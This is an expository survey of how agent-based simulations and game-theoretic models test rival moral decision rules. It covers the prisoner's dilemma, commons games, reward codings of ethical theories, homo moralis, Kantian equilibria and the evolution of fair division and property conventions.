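# Simulated societies as tests of rival moral decision rules

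## Games, outcome measures and the coding of moral theories

A simulated society is a computer program that contains many simple decision-makers, called agents, and a set of rules for what happens when they meet. The programmer gives each agent a way of choosing what to do, runs the program for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and records how the group as a whole fares. Social scientists have used such programs since the 1970s. Lasquety-Reyes (2023), in *Computer Simulations of Ethics*, traces the approach to Thomas Schelling's 1978 model of housing segregation. Two groups of agents start out mixed on a map, and each agent is programmed only to avoid being in an extreme minority among its neighbours. Separate neighbourhoods form even though no agent is programmed to create them.

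Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape (1996) is a grid, usually 50 cells by 50, with sugar concentrated in two places. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) calls it the archetypal agent-based model. Each agent moves to the cell with the most sugar within its range of vision, choosing the nearest if several tie. Giving the agents a few more abilities produces borders and trade across them. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) classifies Sugarscape as a thought experiment because it explores the consequences of a set of assumptions rather than describing a particular real society. Nearly every simulation of moral rules is a thought experiment in this sense.

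Moral rules suit simulation because their effects depend heavily on who else follows them. "Always help" may do very well among helpers but ruin a lone helper among cheats, and it is hard to tell by reasoning alone where one outcome gives way to the other. Researchers could not run the experiment on people, because they would have to assign families to a moral code for generations and arrange for some of them to be cheated. Lasquety-Reyes counts making such experiments possible among the main benefits of agent-based modelling, but found only a few works that explicitly combine it with ethical theory. Much of the evidence comes from game theory, biology and machine learning, often from researchers who had no moral theory in mind.

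### The basic games

Most of these programs have a social dilemma at their core: a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. The standard two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, either to cooperate or to defect. The exact numbers vary between studies. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, use these, with the agent's own payoff first:

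| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings 4 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Because defecting is worth one point more either way, two players who each reason soundly about their own payoff end with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

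Two motives push players towards that result. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call them greed (exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one, 4 against 3) and fear (mutual defection beats being exploited, 1 against 0). On their definition, a game needs only one of the two to count as a social dilemma, provided that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited. The stag hunt has only fear, and chicken has only greed. The prisoner's dilemma has both, which makes it a hard test for any rule meant to produce cooperation. Researchers usually have the players meet repeatedly (the "iterated" version) so that each can respond to the other's past conduct.

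With more than two players, the dilemma takes two forms. One is the public goods game, in which each player can give something up to provide a benefit that everyone shares. Suppose four players hold 10 coins each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and splits it equally. Each player leaves with 20 coins if they all contribute everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. But each coin contributed returns only half a coin to its contributor, so a player who keeps all 10 while the other three contribute everything leaves with 25, and the others leave with 15. Hughes and colleagues built a video-game version called Cleanup, in which five agents eat apples worth one point each. Waste gradually fills the water supply and the apples stop growing, so some agent has to leave the orchard and clean, which earns no points directly.

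The other kind of game involves a commons, a shared resource that its users can exhaust. In Harvest, by the same team, apples grow back only near other apples. The chance of regrowth at each step is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none, so a patch never recovers once agents strip it bare. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a set of similar problems for language-model agents, including a fishery.

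The same moral rule can work differently in the two games because cooperation means holding back in Harvest but cleaning the water in Cleanup. A rule made up only of prohibitions, such as "never strip a patch bare", could keep Harvest going indefinitely. In Cleanup, an agent can obey every prohibition and still let the water fill with waste by staying in the orchard all day.

### Three questions about a rule

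A rule can "work" in several senses, which studies often conflate. The simplest rule in the prisoner's dilemma above is always to cooperate. In a uniform population, where every agent follows it, each agent gets 3 a round, and no other pattern of play gives a higher average.

In a mixed population, a share *p* of the agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and they meet at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability *p* and so earns 3*p* on average. A defector earns an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is one point more than a cooperator at every value of *p*.

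Selection is a further step, in which agents or rules that earn more become more common. Defectors always earn more than cooperators, so the cooperators' share, *p*, falls from any starting value below 1. The average payoff across the population is 1 + 2*p*, so it falls too, from a maximum of 3 towards 1. The rule that produces the best society when everyone follows it therefore cannot survive selection once defectors are present. "Always defect" is evolutionarily stable in this game, since a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 to their 1, but a society that follows it gets only a third of the payoff it could have had.

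The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments made the iterated game famous, separated some of these questions early. In the preface to his book on the evolution of cooperation, he asks whether a strategy can thrive among players who use many different strategies and, separately, when it can resist invasion once a whole group has adopted it. The University of Michigan Ford School's profile *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation* lists the questions that he and the biologist William Hamilton posed in 1981 as robustness, stability and initial viability, or whether a strategy can get a foothold at all. Robustness concerns mixed populations, and the other two concern selection. The list omits Kant's question about a uniform population, for which Lasquety-Reyes quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's everyday version, "What if everybody did that?"

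A rule can do well when everyone follows it, which is Kant's question, and still do badly against other rules, which is Axelrod's. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) designed a learning method in which each agent picks the action it would want all agents to pick. Groups of up to 200 agents cooperated in their tests, but they acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to defection. They defend it by arguing that copies of one AI system naturally face one another, and where that holds, the uniform population is the one that matters.

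Readers can also mistake learning for selection. Tennant and colleagues ran populations of 16 agents through 30,000 episodes, with eight agents of one moral type and one agent of each of the other eight types. The agents' behaviour changes a great deal during a run, but each agent keeps its moral type, so the mix of types stays the same. The design can therefore show how utilitarian agents fare among others and how they affect their neighbours' behaviour, but not whether utilitarianism would spread.

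### Measuring how a society has done

At the end of a run the researcher has thousands of individual payoffs and needs a few numbers to describe them. Perolat and colleagues set the pattern in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Their "Utilitarian" measure is the total reward of all agents per time step. "Sustainability" is the average time at which rewards arrive, so a group that eats everything in the opening minutes scores low. "Peace" counts the steps that agents spend free of a penalty their rivals can impose. "Equality" is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

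Equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the total that agent *i* has collected and N is the number of agents. The formula adds up the gaps between every pair of agents and scales the sum by the total harvest.

Later studies kept these core measures and added others. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) measures how evenly the agents share the labour, which detects cases where one agent cleans and the others eat. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) reports the well-being of the worst-off agent and how long the society lasts. For GovSim, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) reports the number of periods the resource stays above a minimum level and the percentage of actions that take more than the resource can sustain.

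These numbers can disagree completely. Imagine four agents and three possible harvests:

| Harvest | Total | Gini coefficient | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 6, 3, 3 | 32 | 0.42 | 3 |
| 9, 6, 5, 5 | 25 | 0.13 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

The first harvest is best by total, the second by the position of the worst-off, and the third by the Gini coefficient. Outcomes like the third do occur. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a learning system that managed a shared resource produced, in simulated games, a surplus about 150% greater than that of the best simpler scheme. Its Gini coefficient was still worse than that of equal division, because the coefficient is lowest after a collapse, when nobody gets anything. Similarly, in the coin-sharing game for small groups presented in *Trust-ya* (2021), payoffs are very equal and very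 low when every agent takes in every round. Survival is also an incomplete measure, since a village that never fishes keeps its lake full for ever but catches nothing.

Equality figures from different studies may also not be comparable, because the Gini coefficient can be scaled differently. *Trust-ya* gives its maximum as 1 − 1/N, so with two players it cannot exceed 0.5. Tennant and colleagues use a two-player variant that ranges from 0 to 1. When one player gets 4 and the other gets 0, equality is 0.5 under the standard formula and 0 under their variant.

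Each measure reflects a view about what matters. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) observes that computer scientists treat the sum of individual utilities as social welfare, often without considering other ways to think about social good. The name Perolat and colleagues chose for their measure acknowledges the view behind it. In the study by Tennant and colleagues, two measures use exactly the rewards that agents are trained to maximize. Collective reward is the sum of the utilitarian agents' own reward, and equality is the average of the equality agents' own reward. If a population of utilitarians scores highest on collective reward, that is evidence that the training worked, but very little evidence for utilitarianism.

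An outcome measure can also favor agents that follow rules. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), simulated agents had an assigned task and could also rescue victims they came across, sometimes by entering hazardous regions that a norm prohibited. The utilitarian agent broke the norm most often, while the agents with the norm built in as a constraint kept to it, a result that their design almost guaranteed. The number of rescues is more interesting, because in this setting an agent that combined utilitarian reasoning with the constraint rescued more victims than the purely utilitarian agent did.

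The yardsticks can conflict only when there are several parties with different payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the largest sum and the largest minimum are the same with a single agent, but can select different outcomes of one game with several agents. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they select the same outcome, since mutual cooperation has both the largest sum (6) and the largest minimum (3). If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is raised from 4 to 7, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the largest sum is now 7, which occurs when one player exploits the other, so anyone who scores by total payoff must rank exploitation above mutual cooperation.

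In a 2010 book that Lasquety-Reyes discusses, Mascaro and colleagues held that act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the total good it produces, is the only ethical system that lets anyone measure a simulation's outcomes and call them better or worse. They thought other theories depend on the meaning of duties or virtues, so a program would first have to understand language. Lasquety-Reyes disagrees, and he seems to be right about measurement, since a minimum or a count of broken rules is as easy to compute as a sum. But he cannot give a reason to prefer one of these measures, and running a simulation would not provide one.

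### Turning theories into rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts over time towards the actions that bring higher numbers. A researcher can therefore give an agent a moral aim by changing the number. Tennant and colleagues replace the game payoff with an intrinsic reward that stands for a theory. Write M for the moral agent's own payoff in a round and O for its opponent's:

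- Utilitarian: M + O.
- Equality: 1 − |M − O| / (M + O).
- Deontological: −5 for defecting against someone who last cooperated, otherwise 0.
- Kindness: +5 for cooperating, otherwise 0.

The constant 5 is a choice. Tennant and colleagues wanted a signal of about the size of the largest payoff in the game, and found that smaller values did not change the overall results. The four outcomes of a round then yield these rewards:

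| Agent, partner | Own payoff | Utilitarian | Equality | Deontological (if partner last cooperated) | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 1 | −5 | 0 |

The utilitarian agent faces no dilemma, because cooperating is always the better choice. It yields 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 4 instead of 2 against a defector. Even with a partner who always defects, the agent gives up 1 point and the partner gains 3, so the total rises. Much of this generosity comes from the payoffs, though. If the prize for exploitation is 7 instead of 4, the same formula gives 7 for defecting against a cooperator and 6 for cooperating, so the utilitarian agent exploits cooperators.

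The equality agent receives a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation and the same for mutual defection. If it expects its partner to cooperate with probability *q*, its expected reward is *q* for cooperating and 1 − *q* for defecting, so it cooperates only when it thinks its partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Two such agents can settle into mutual defection, where each scores 1 point in the game instead of 3 but still receives the maximum reward, and so has no incentive to change. Tennant and colleagues say this is why their equality agents never learned to cooperate fully.

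Woodgate and colleagues instead base an egalitarian rule on maximin, the principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, of making the worst-off as well off as possible. If the reward is the lower of the two payoffs in a round, the rewards down the rows of the table are 3, 0, 0 and 1, so shared success no longer ties with shared failure. The agent then cooperates when 3*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, that is, when it puts the chance that its partner will cooperate above one in four. If it is certain that its partner will defect, it still defects, because the worse-off player then gets 1 rather than 0.

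Woodgate and colleagues train their agents on a milder version. The agents forage for berries, and an agent receives +0.4 when it raises the well-being of the worst-off and −0.4 when it could have done so but did not. These are added to ordinary rewards, such as 0.8 for eating a berry. The difference between helping and neglecting the worst-off is therefore 0.8, the same as the reward for eating one berry, which falls short of giving the worst-off priority.

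Hughes and colleagues use a third egalitarian coding, taken from the economists Fehr and Schmidt. The agent values an outcome at its own payoff, minus a penalty of α for each point by which others are ahead of it and β for each point by which it is ahead of others. These penalties are crude stand-ins for envy and guilt. In the game above, exploiting a cooperator is then worth 4 − 4β, so cooperation is the better reply if β is above one quarter. Defecting is still the better reply to a defector, however large β is, because it leaves the agent with 1 and no penalty, while cooperating leaves it with 0 and a penalty of 4α.

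The deontological column in the table applies only when the partner cooperated last time. If the partner defected, the reward is 0 whatever the agent does. The rule bans only betrayal and requires neither forgiveness nor retaliation. An agent with this reward can therefore avoid ever breaking the rule by playing with habitual defectors, since it has no chance to betray them. When Tennant and colleagues let agents choose their partners, the deontological agents did pick aggressive ones, and fared worse as a result.

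Kindness is unconditional cooperation. In this game it leads to the same moves as the utilitarian reward, so someone who saw only the moves could not tell which theory the programmer had used. The two lead to different moves once the payoffs change.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, are uneasy about the assumption behind this approach, that moral good is one more goal to express as a reward. They say the criteria for calling such an agent's behaviour moral are often unclear. They also draw on a philosophical distinction between good and bad, which come in degrees, and right and wrong, which do not. Rewards come in degrees, so a penalty of 5 fits the idea of a bad outcome better than the idea of a forbidden act, because an agent with enough to gain elsewhere will accept the penalty.

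*Bounded Morality* (2026) instead codes deontology as a hard constraint that removes forbidden acts from the agent's options. It codes act utilitarianism as a sum over time and contractualism (the view that principles must be justifiable to each person) as the outcome for whoever fares worst, and it calls these codings caricatures. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, similarly concedes that such agents in general hold a "rather thin version" of a theory. A deontological agent follows rules but does not discover them or obey them for the sake of the moral law, and a consequentialist agent maximises a utility function it was given, so any moral reasoning is left to the designer.

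### One label for different rules

Two studies can therefore use the same word for agents that behave quite differently. The meaning of "deontological" varies most. For Tennant and colleagues, it means a ban on defecting against someone whose last move was to cooperate. In *The paradox of effective altruism*, a simulation of charitable giving, it means giving a fixed share of one's income regardless of how much good the gift does. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, it means staying out of places that a norm forbids. Bharadwaj and colleagues call their agents Kantian because each compares only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike (3 for universal cooperation and 1 for universal defection) and chooses the action with the better outcome.

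Lasquety-Reyes proposes another Kantian agent, which runs a simulation inside the simulation before it acts. It works out what its world would be like if all the other agents did the same, and acts only if that world would be sustainable and balanced. As an example of balance, he suggests that every agent should hold at least 1% of the wealth and none more than 10%, which builds an egalitarian standard into a deontological rule.

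These differences affect how easily an agent can be exploited. When a partner always defects, the first of these agents has no reason to prefer either action, the fixed-share giver keeps giving, and the agent of Bharadwaj and colleagues keeps cooperating. Readers therefore need to know which rule the programmer wrote before they can interpret a finding that "deontological agents do well" or "are easy prey".

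Other labels are only a little better. Tennant and colleagues class their equality agent under virtue ethics, though most readers would call its rule egalitarian. The "virtue agent" in *Ethics, Prosperity, and Society* follows a different rule. It has an adjustable level of ethics and decides by morally evaluating past interactions. Even two agents that can both fairly be called "egalitarian" can treat the same doubtful partner in opposite ways, as the thresholds of one half and one quarter show.

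Rights are the largest gap in how moral theories are coded. A right in the ordinary sense is a claim that its holder can insist on, waive or seek redress for, and few studies code anything of the sort. A hard constraint that stops an agent from taking what belongs to another is rights-based in a sense, but it is only a property of the agent that obeys it. Lasquety-Reyes reports a 2008 proposal by Alicia Ruvinsky to describe every ethical theory by its settings for rights, liberties and duties, and then let agents with different settings live together. She suggested, for instance, a prisoner's dilemma in which half the population is Kantian and half is rational in the economist's sense. Her article did not include an implementation.

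Part of the problem is that the standard games do not involve property. Neither move in the prisoner's dilemma is a theft, and the apples in Harvest belong to nobody until somebody eats them. One of the scenarios that Woodgate and colleagues use does include property, since each agent has its own allotment. But the program stops agents from harvesting anywhere else, so no agent can choose between respecting a neighbour's plot and raiding it. *Ethics, Prosperity, and Society* comes closer with a game in which agents can donate to one another or steal. Even there, a ban on stealing would only place a duty on the would-be thief, and the victim would still need some way to object.

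## Mathematical models of which moral rules can spread

One equation is enough to describe selection, and with it a researcher can often work out on paper whether a rule would spread. Let *x* be a rule's share of the population in one generation. Its share in the next generation is

*x* × (average payoff of the rule's followers ÷ average payoff of the whole population)

A rule's share of the population therefore grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when its payoff is below average. This is called the replicator dynamics. In the continuous version, the growth rate is the rule's payoff minus the average. The model most obviously describes biological evolution, in which successful organisms leave more offspring. In *Reply to critics*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1999) argues that it can also model culture, because people imitate one another.

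In the same prisoner's dilemma as before, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and exploitation pays the defector 4 and the cooperator 0. If 90% of the agents always cooperate, the rest always defect, and they meet at random, the cooperators earn 2.7 on average, against 2.8 for the population as a whole, so their share falls to 87% in one generation. The decline then speeds up. Cooperators make up 51% of the population after six generations and 4% after ten, by which time the average payoff has fallen to about 1.1.

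Testing a rule for evolutionary stability is a shortcut that skips this history and examines only a possible end point. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, trace the idea to a 1973 article by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. A rule is stable if, when almost everyone follows it, any newcomer with a different rule does worse than the established agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, "always defect" is stable and "always cooperate" is not.

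Both results assume that partners meet at random. Defectors do better under random pairing, but Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, point out that the reverse is true when like pairs with like often enough. In this game it is easy to calculate how often. Suppose an agent meets its own kind a fraction *e* of the time and a random member of the population otherwise. Among their own kind, cooperators earn 3 and defectors earn 1, so cooperators lead by 2 points. In random meetings they trail by 1. Their overall lead is 2*e* − (1 − *e*), which is 3*e* − 1. Cooperators therefore take over from any starting share if *e* is above one third, and die out if it is below. (Repeated meetings with the same partner offer another escape, which Axelrod's tournaments explored.)

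### Homo moralis

These calculations model the spread of fixed moves. In *Homo Moralis* (2012), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull model the spread of preferences instead. Each agent does whatever best satisfies its own preferences, but the success of its type depends only on game payoffs. An agent that loves helping others could be fully satisfied while its type dies out.

One family of preferences turns out to be special. An agent that Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* values an action at

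(1 − *k*) × (its own payoff, given what its partner does) + *k* × (its own payoff if its partner acted as it does)

The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. At *k* = 0 the agent is purely selfish. At *k* = 1 it ignores what its partner is doing and picks the action that would be best if everyone picked it, which is how Alger and Weibull interpret Kant's categorical imperative. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agents are at this end of the scale.

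With the payoffs above, the agent's two actions have these values:

| Agent's action | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3*k* |
| Defect | 4 − 3*k* | 1 |

For an agent with degree of morality *k*, cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator when 3 ≥ 4 − 3*k*, and against a defector when 3*k* ≥ 1. Both conditions simplify to *k* ≥ 1/3, so the agent switches from always defecting to always cooperating as *k* passes one third.

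The switch is this abrupt only because of the particular numbers used. Alger and Weibull also plot a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. In that game, agents always defect when *k* is at most 1/4 and always cooperate when *k* is at least 2/3. In between they randomise. For example, an agent with *k* = 1/2 cooperates two-thirds of the time. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, says that homo moralis behaves selfishly in the prisoner's dilemma unless *k* is exactly 1, but both examples contradict that.

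Alger and Weibull proved that selection favours the *k* equal to the "index of assortativity". This index measures how much more likely agents are to meet a given type if they belong to it themselves. It is 0 when agents meet at random and 1 when they meet only their own type, and it has the same role as *e* in the earlier calculation.

When a few newcomers enter a large population where everyone else behaves alike, each newcomer has a probability equal to the index of meeting another newcomer, who acts as it does. Otherwise it meets an established agent. Its average payoff is therefore given by the homo moralis formula with *k* set to the index. If the established agents already maximise that formula, they are doing what would be best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can beat them by acting differently.

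The theorem assumes a large population whose agents meet in pairs to play a symmetric game, one that looks the same from either side. Agents know how common each type is, but they cannot see their partner's preferences or choose their partners. If the favoured type also has a single best reply to its own equilibrium behaviour, it resists every type that would act differently. A type that settles on some other behaviour can be invaded, provided that the possible newcomers include agents committed to each available action. The theorem identifies which behaviour can persist but not which motives, because a type with different preferences that acts in the same way earns the same payoff and can also persist.

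When agents can see what their partners care about, selection usually favours something other than selfishness, even if they meet at random. A known hatred of unfair offers, for example, can benefit an agent by changing how others behave. If preferences are hidden and meetings are random, the favoured *k* is 0. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains that selection then favours *Homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of standard economics.

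How much morality the theorem predicts therefore depends on how societies bring people together. Alger and Weibull calculate the index for several cases:

| Who interacts | Index of assortativity |
|---|---|
| Full siblings who take their values from their parents | 1/2 |
| Half-siblings who do the same | 1/4 |
| Siblings, if a fraction *d* of couples divorce and have the next child with someone else | 1/2 − *d*/4 |
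| Business partners, if a fraction *s* team up with a former schoolmate | *s* |
| Hunting partners, if a fraction *m* of young men move to another community | 1 − *m* |

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, full siblings would come to cooperate, but half-siblings would not. Hunters would cooperate as long as fewer than two thirds of young men moved away. Alger and Weibull expect people to have a separate degree of morality for each kind of interaction, so the same person would be quite moral at home and quite selfish in an anonymous market.

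The most doubtful condition is that agents do not choose their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), agents can leave one partner for another, and the types that prevail are "parochial efficient", meaning that they sort themselves by group and, within the group, maximise the pair's joint payoff. This is much closer to a utilitarian rule than a Kantian one, although it counts the payoffs of only a small circle of people.

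Homo moralis also differs from an altruist. An altruist values its own payoff plus *a* times its partner's, and at *a* = 1 this is the utilitarian reward that Tennant and colleagues used. In the worked example, an altruist also switches to cooperation at exactly one third, so their choices in that game don't distinguish them.

Alger and Weibull describe a game, which they credit to the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which people can be better off meeting an egoist than a Kantian. Each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0.5 (the original allows any value between 0 and 1). If both choose B, each gets nothing. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. A fully Kantian agent randomises, choosing A 60% of the time, because that is the best policy for everyone to share. Suppose a visitor comes to a country where everyone always plays A. A selfish visitor would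 play B, earning 1 instead of 0.5 and giving its host 2, the highest payoff in the game. An altruist would do the same. A Kantian visitor would give its host only 1.1 on average.

### When rival theories recommend the same thing

The economist John Roemer turned Kant's test into a description of how a whole group behaves. In the usual Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its action alone. In Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, no player would want everyone to change in the same way, for example by working 10% less.

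Kordonis (2016), in *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, illustrates the difference between Nash and Kantian equilibria with a large group of fishers. A fisher who puts in effort *u* earns *u* × (1 − the average effort) − *u*². At the Nash equilibrium, everyone's effort is 1/3, nobody gains by changing alone, and each earns 0.111. But every fisher would prefer that all of them cut back by a quarter, to the Kantian equilibrium of 1/4, where each earns 0.125.

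Kordonis also considers fishers who imagine that only a fraction *α* of the others would follow their example, and who settle at an effort of 1/(3 + *α*). He reports that these partly Kantian fishers do better than partly altruistic ones, but the difference comes from how he scales altruism. Altruists who give others' payoffs a weight of *α* relative to their own also fish at 1/(3 + *α*). His more serious objection is to Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, which depends on the status quo when people start from different positions, and can be efficient but "fundamentally unjust". Someone who fares very badly under it may see no reason to keep cooperating.

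Istrate compares the Kantian solution with a utilitarian one, maximising the sum of expected payoffs, and a Rawlsian one, maximising the expected payoff of the worst-off player. He proves that the three coincide in symmetric games where, for any outcome, some outcome in which everyone acts alike is at least as good for every player. (If several Kantian solutions tie, a lottery among them also counts.) Suppose two friends get 5 each if they meet at the café, 3 each if they meet at the station and nothing if they miss each other. Both go to the café under all three theories, so simulating this game could not produce evidence for one theory over another.

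The prisoner's dilemma falls outside the theorem because neither player can get the exploiter's payoff of 4 when both act alike. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation is still the solution under all three theories. Raising the exploiter's payoff from 4 to 7 makes exploitation the utilitarian choice, but a Kantian who must either cooperate or defect still cooperates. The Rawlsian solution is to toss a coin for the role of exploiter, because an expected 3.5 each is better than a certain 3. Istrate gives a simpler example in which two people choose a concert to attend together. One concert is worth 6 to the first person and 1 to the second, and the other is worth 3 and 2. The utilitarian solution is the first concert, and the Rawlsian solution is the second.

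Rules that lead to the same choices in a social dilemma can also lead to different choices when the task changes. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) studies agents who act for one another. In a Berge equilibrium, everyone else does whatever is best for each agent, given that agent's own action. Such agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, since each player is better off when its partner cooperates. In symmetric games, efficient Berge equilibria are generally also Kantian equilibria.

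Savva and colleagues ask whether a society of such altruists could run good institutions. A planner who does not know what people want has to design a procedure, such as a voting rule, whose equilibria always produce the outcomes that a social goal prescribes. The paper assumes that people may rank the options in any order, without ties, and that the goal never selects an option when everyone prefers a particular alternative. Savva and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the planner can achieve only dictatorships, in which one fixed person always gets their favourite option. This restriction does not apply to groups of three or more self-interested agents, who can, for instance, use a "king-maker" rule under which one person picks who will decide.

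Altruists make a planner's task harder because they protect one another. In equilibrium, an agent's outcome cannot be worse than what the other agents could secure for it, and a procedure that has to work for every possible set of preferences cannot honour all these protections at once. Savva and colleagues call this loss an "altruism tax" because a planner can achieve everything with selfish agents that is achievable with altruists, and more.

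This result is strong, but it concerns a rather extreme altruist and allows people to have any preferences at all. Savva and colleagues cite studies in which milder altruism brings the supply of public goods closer to the efficient level, and they note Roemer's finding that an efficient, non-dictatorial division is achievable with Kantian agents in economic settings. The theorem does not involve selection, so it cannot show whether strategic altruists would spread. But it means that a rule's success in the prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence of how well its followers could govern themselves.

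### The equal split

The best-known model of how egalitarian rules spread is a game called divide-the-cake. Two players each claim a share of a cake without consulting the other. If the claims add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they claimed; otherwise, neither gets anything. Any pair of claims that exactly uses up the cake is a Nash equilibrium, yet in laboratory experiments most people claim half. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms used the replicator dynamics to investigate why.

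His simplest model has three rules, which claim a third, a half and two thirds of the cake:

| Rule | Meets modest | Meets fair | Meets greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (claims 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair (claims 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy (claims 2/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The fair strategy is the only one of the three that is evolutionarily stable. But a population can also settle into a mixture of half greedy and half modest agents, who each get a third of a cake on average. A lone fair agent in that population gets only a quarter on average, because it gets half a cake when it meets a modest agent and nothing when it meets a greedy one. Selection therefore maintains the mixture, even though it wastes a third of all the cake. When partners meet at random, more starting populations lead to fairness than to this mixture, but a substantial share lead to the mixture.

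Fair agents, like cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, do better when they tend to meet their own kind. A fair agent that enters the trap and meets its own kind a fraction *e* of the time earns *e*/2 + 1/4, which is more than the one third that others earn there if *e* is above one sixth. Skyrms's simulations are consistent with this. When *e* is 0.2, the trap virtually disappears, and almost every starting mixture of the three rules ends with everyone claiming half. Geography can have a similar effect. Skyrms and J. McKenzie Alexander placed agents on a grid where they bargain with neighbours and copy the more successful ones. This also promotes equal sharing, because fair agents in a cluster mostly deal with each other.

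D'Arms and colleagues accept Skyrms's calculations but question his assumption about which agents meet. Their own version, with finite populations, closely reproduced his results. They then considered which meetings would benefit each type. Fair agents gain by meeting each other. Modest agents get a third whomever they meet, so they gain nothing by being selective. Greedy agents get nothing from each other, so they do better by avoiding their own kind. When only the fair agents could seek out their own kind, again at a strength of 0.2, the trap reappeared. When greedy agents could avoid one another equally well, the set of starting populations that led to the trap grew by about 67%. Reducing the payoffs of agents that were selective enlarged it by roughly another 13%.

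The results also depend on which rules the model includes. Barrett and colleagues add an agent that tosses a coin each time to choose between claiming a third and two thirds. Once this rule is common, its followers earn a third on average, while a newcomer who always claims half earns a quarter. The coin-toss rule is therefore evolutionarily stable, as is the equal split. Barrett and colleagues could not determine which of the two is more robust.

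An agent that claims half the cake need not care about equality. It would claim half even if its partner were starving or had baked the cake. The model is therefore much better evidence about whether equal division can become a custom than about whether agents with egalitarian aims, such as those Woodgate and colleagues trained, would prosper.

### Respect for possession

Modeling rights-based rules requires a game in which agents can own things. Maynard Smith's hawk-dove game, a model of contests between animals, can be adapted for this. Two agents want the same resource, worth 4 points. Hawks fight for it, and the loser of a fight is injured and loses 8 points. Doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. Two hawks average −2 each, a hawk that meets a dove gets 4 while the dove gets 0, and two doves get 2 each. With only these two rules, the population settles at half hawks and half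 doves, and everyone averages 1 point.

Suppose one of the two agents always arrives first, and each agent is first in half its contests. Maynard Smith considered a rule he called "bourgeois", under which an agent fights like a hawk for what it holds and gives way like a dove when the other agent holds it. When everyone follows this "owner keeps" rule, nobody gets hurt and the average payoff is 2. A hawk that enters this population wins 4 when it arrives first, because the other agent gives way, and loses 2 on average when it attacks an owner, so it averages 1. A dove also averages 1. Since both do worse than agents that follow the rule, the rule is evolutionarily stable.

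This is closer to a right than a ban on stealing is, because the holder can insist on its claim. But it is still far from a rule against taking what belongs to others whatever the payoff. Intruders hold back because they could lose more in a fight than the resource is worth. If the resource were worth 10 points instead of 4, attacking an owner would bring an average of 1 point and giving way would still bring 0, so intruders would stop respecting possession.

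The rule also does not depend on how agents acquired what they hold. An agent that never arrives first gets nothing by giving way and −2 by attacking, so it also does better by respecting ownership. A society in which a few agents hold everything can therefore be as stable as one in which everyone has a turn.

The opposite rule, "intruder keeps", works equally well. The holder gives way to any challenger, so again nobody fights, everyone averages 2, and a newcomer averages 1. Any visible difference between the two agents could settle the contest, which is why game theorists treat possession as a convention, like driving on the left.

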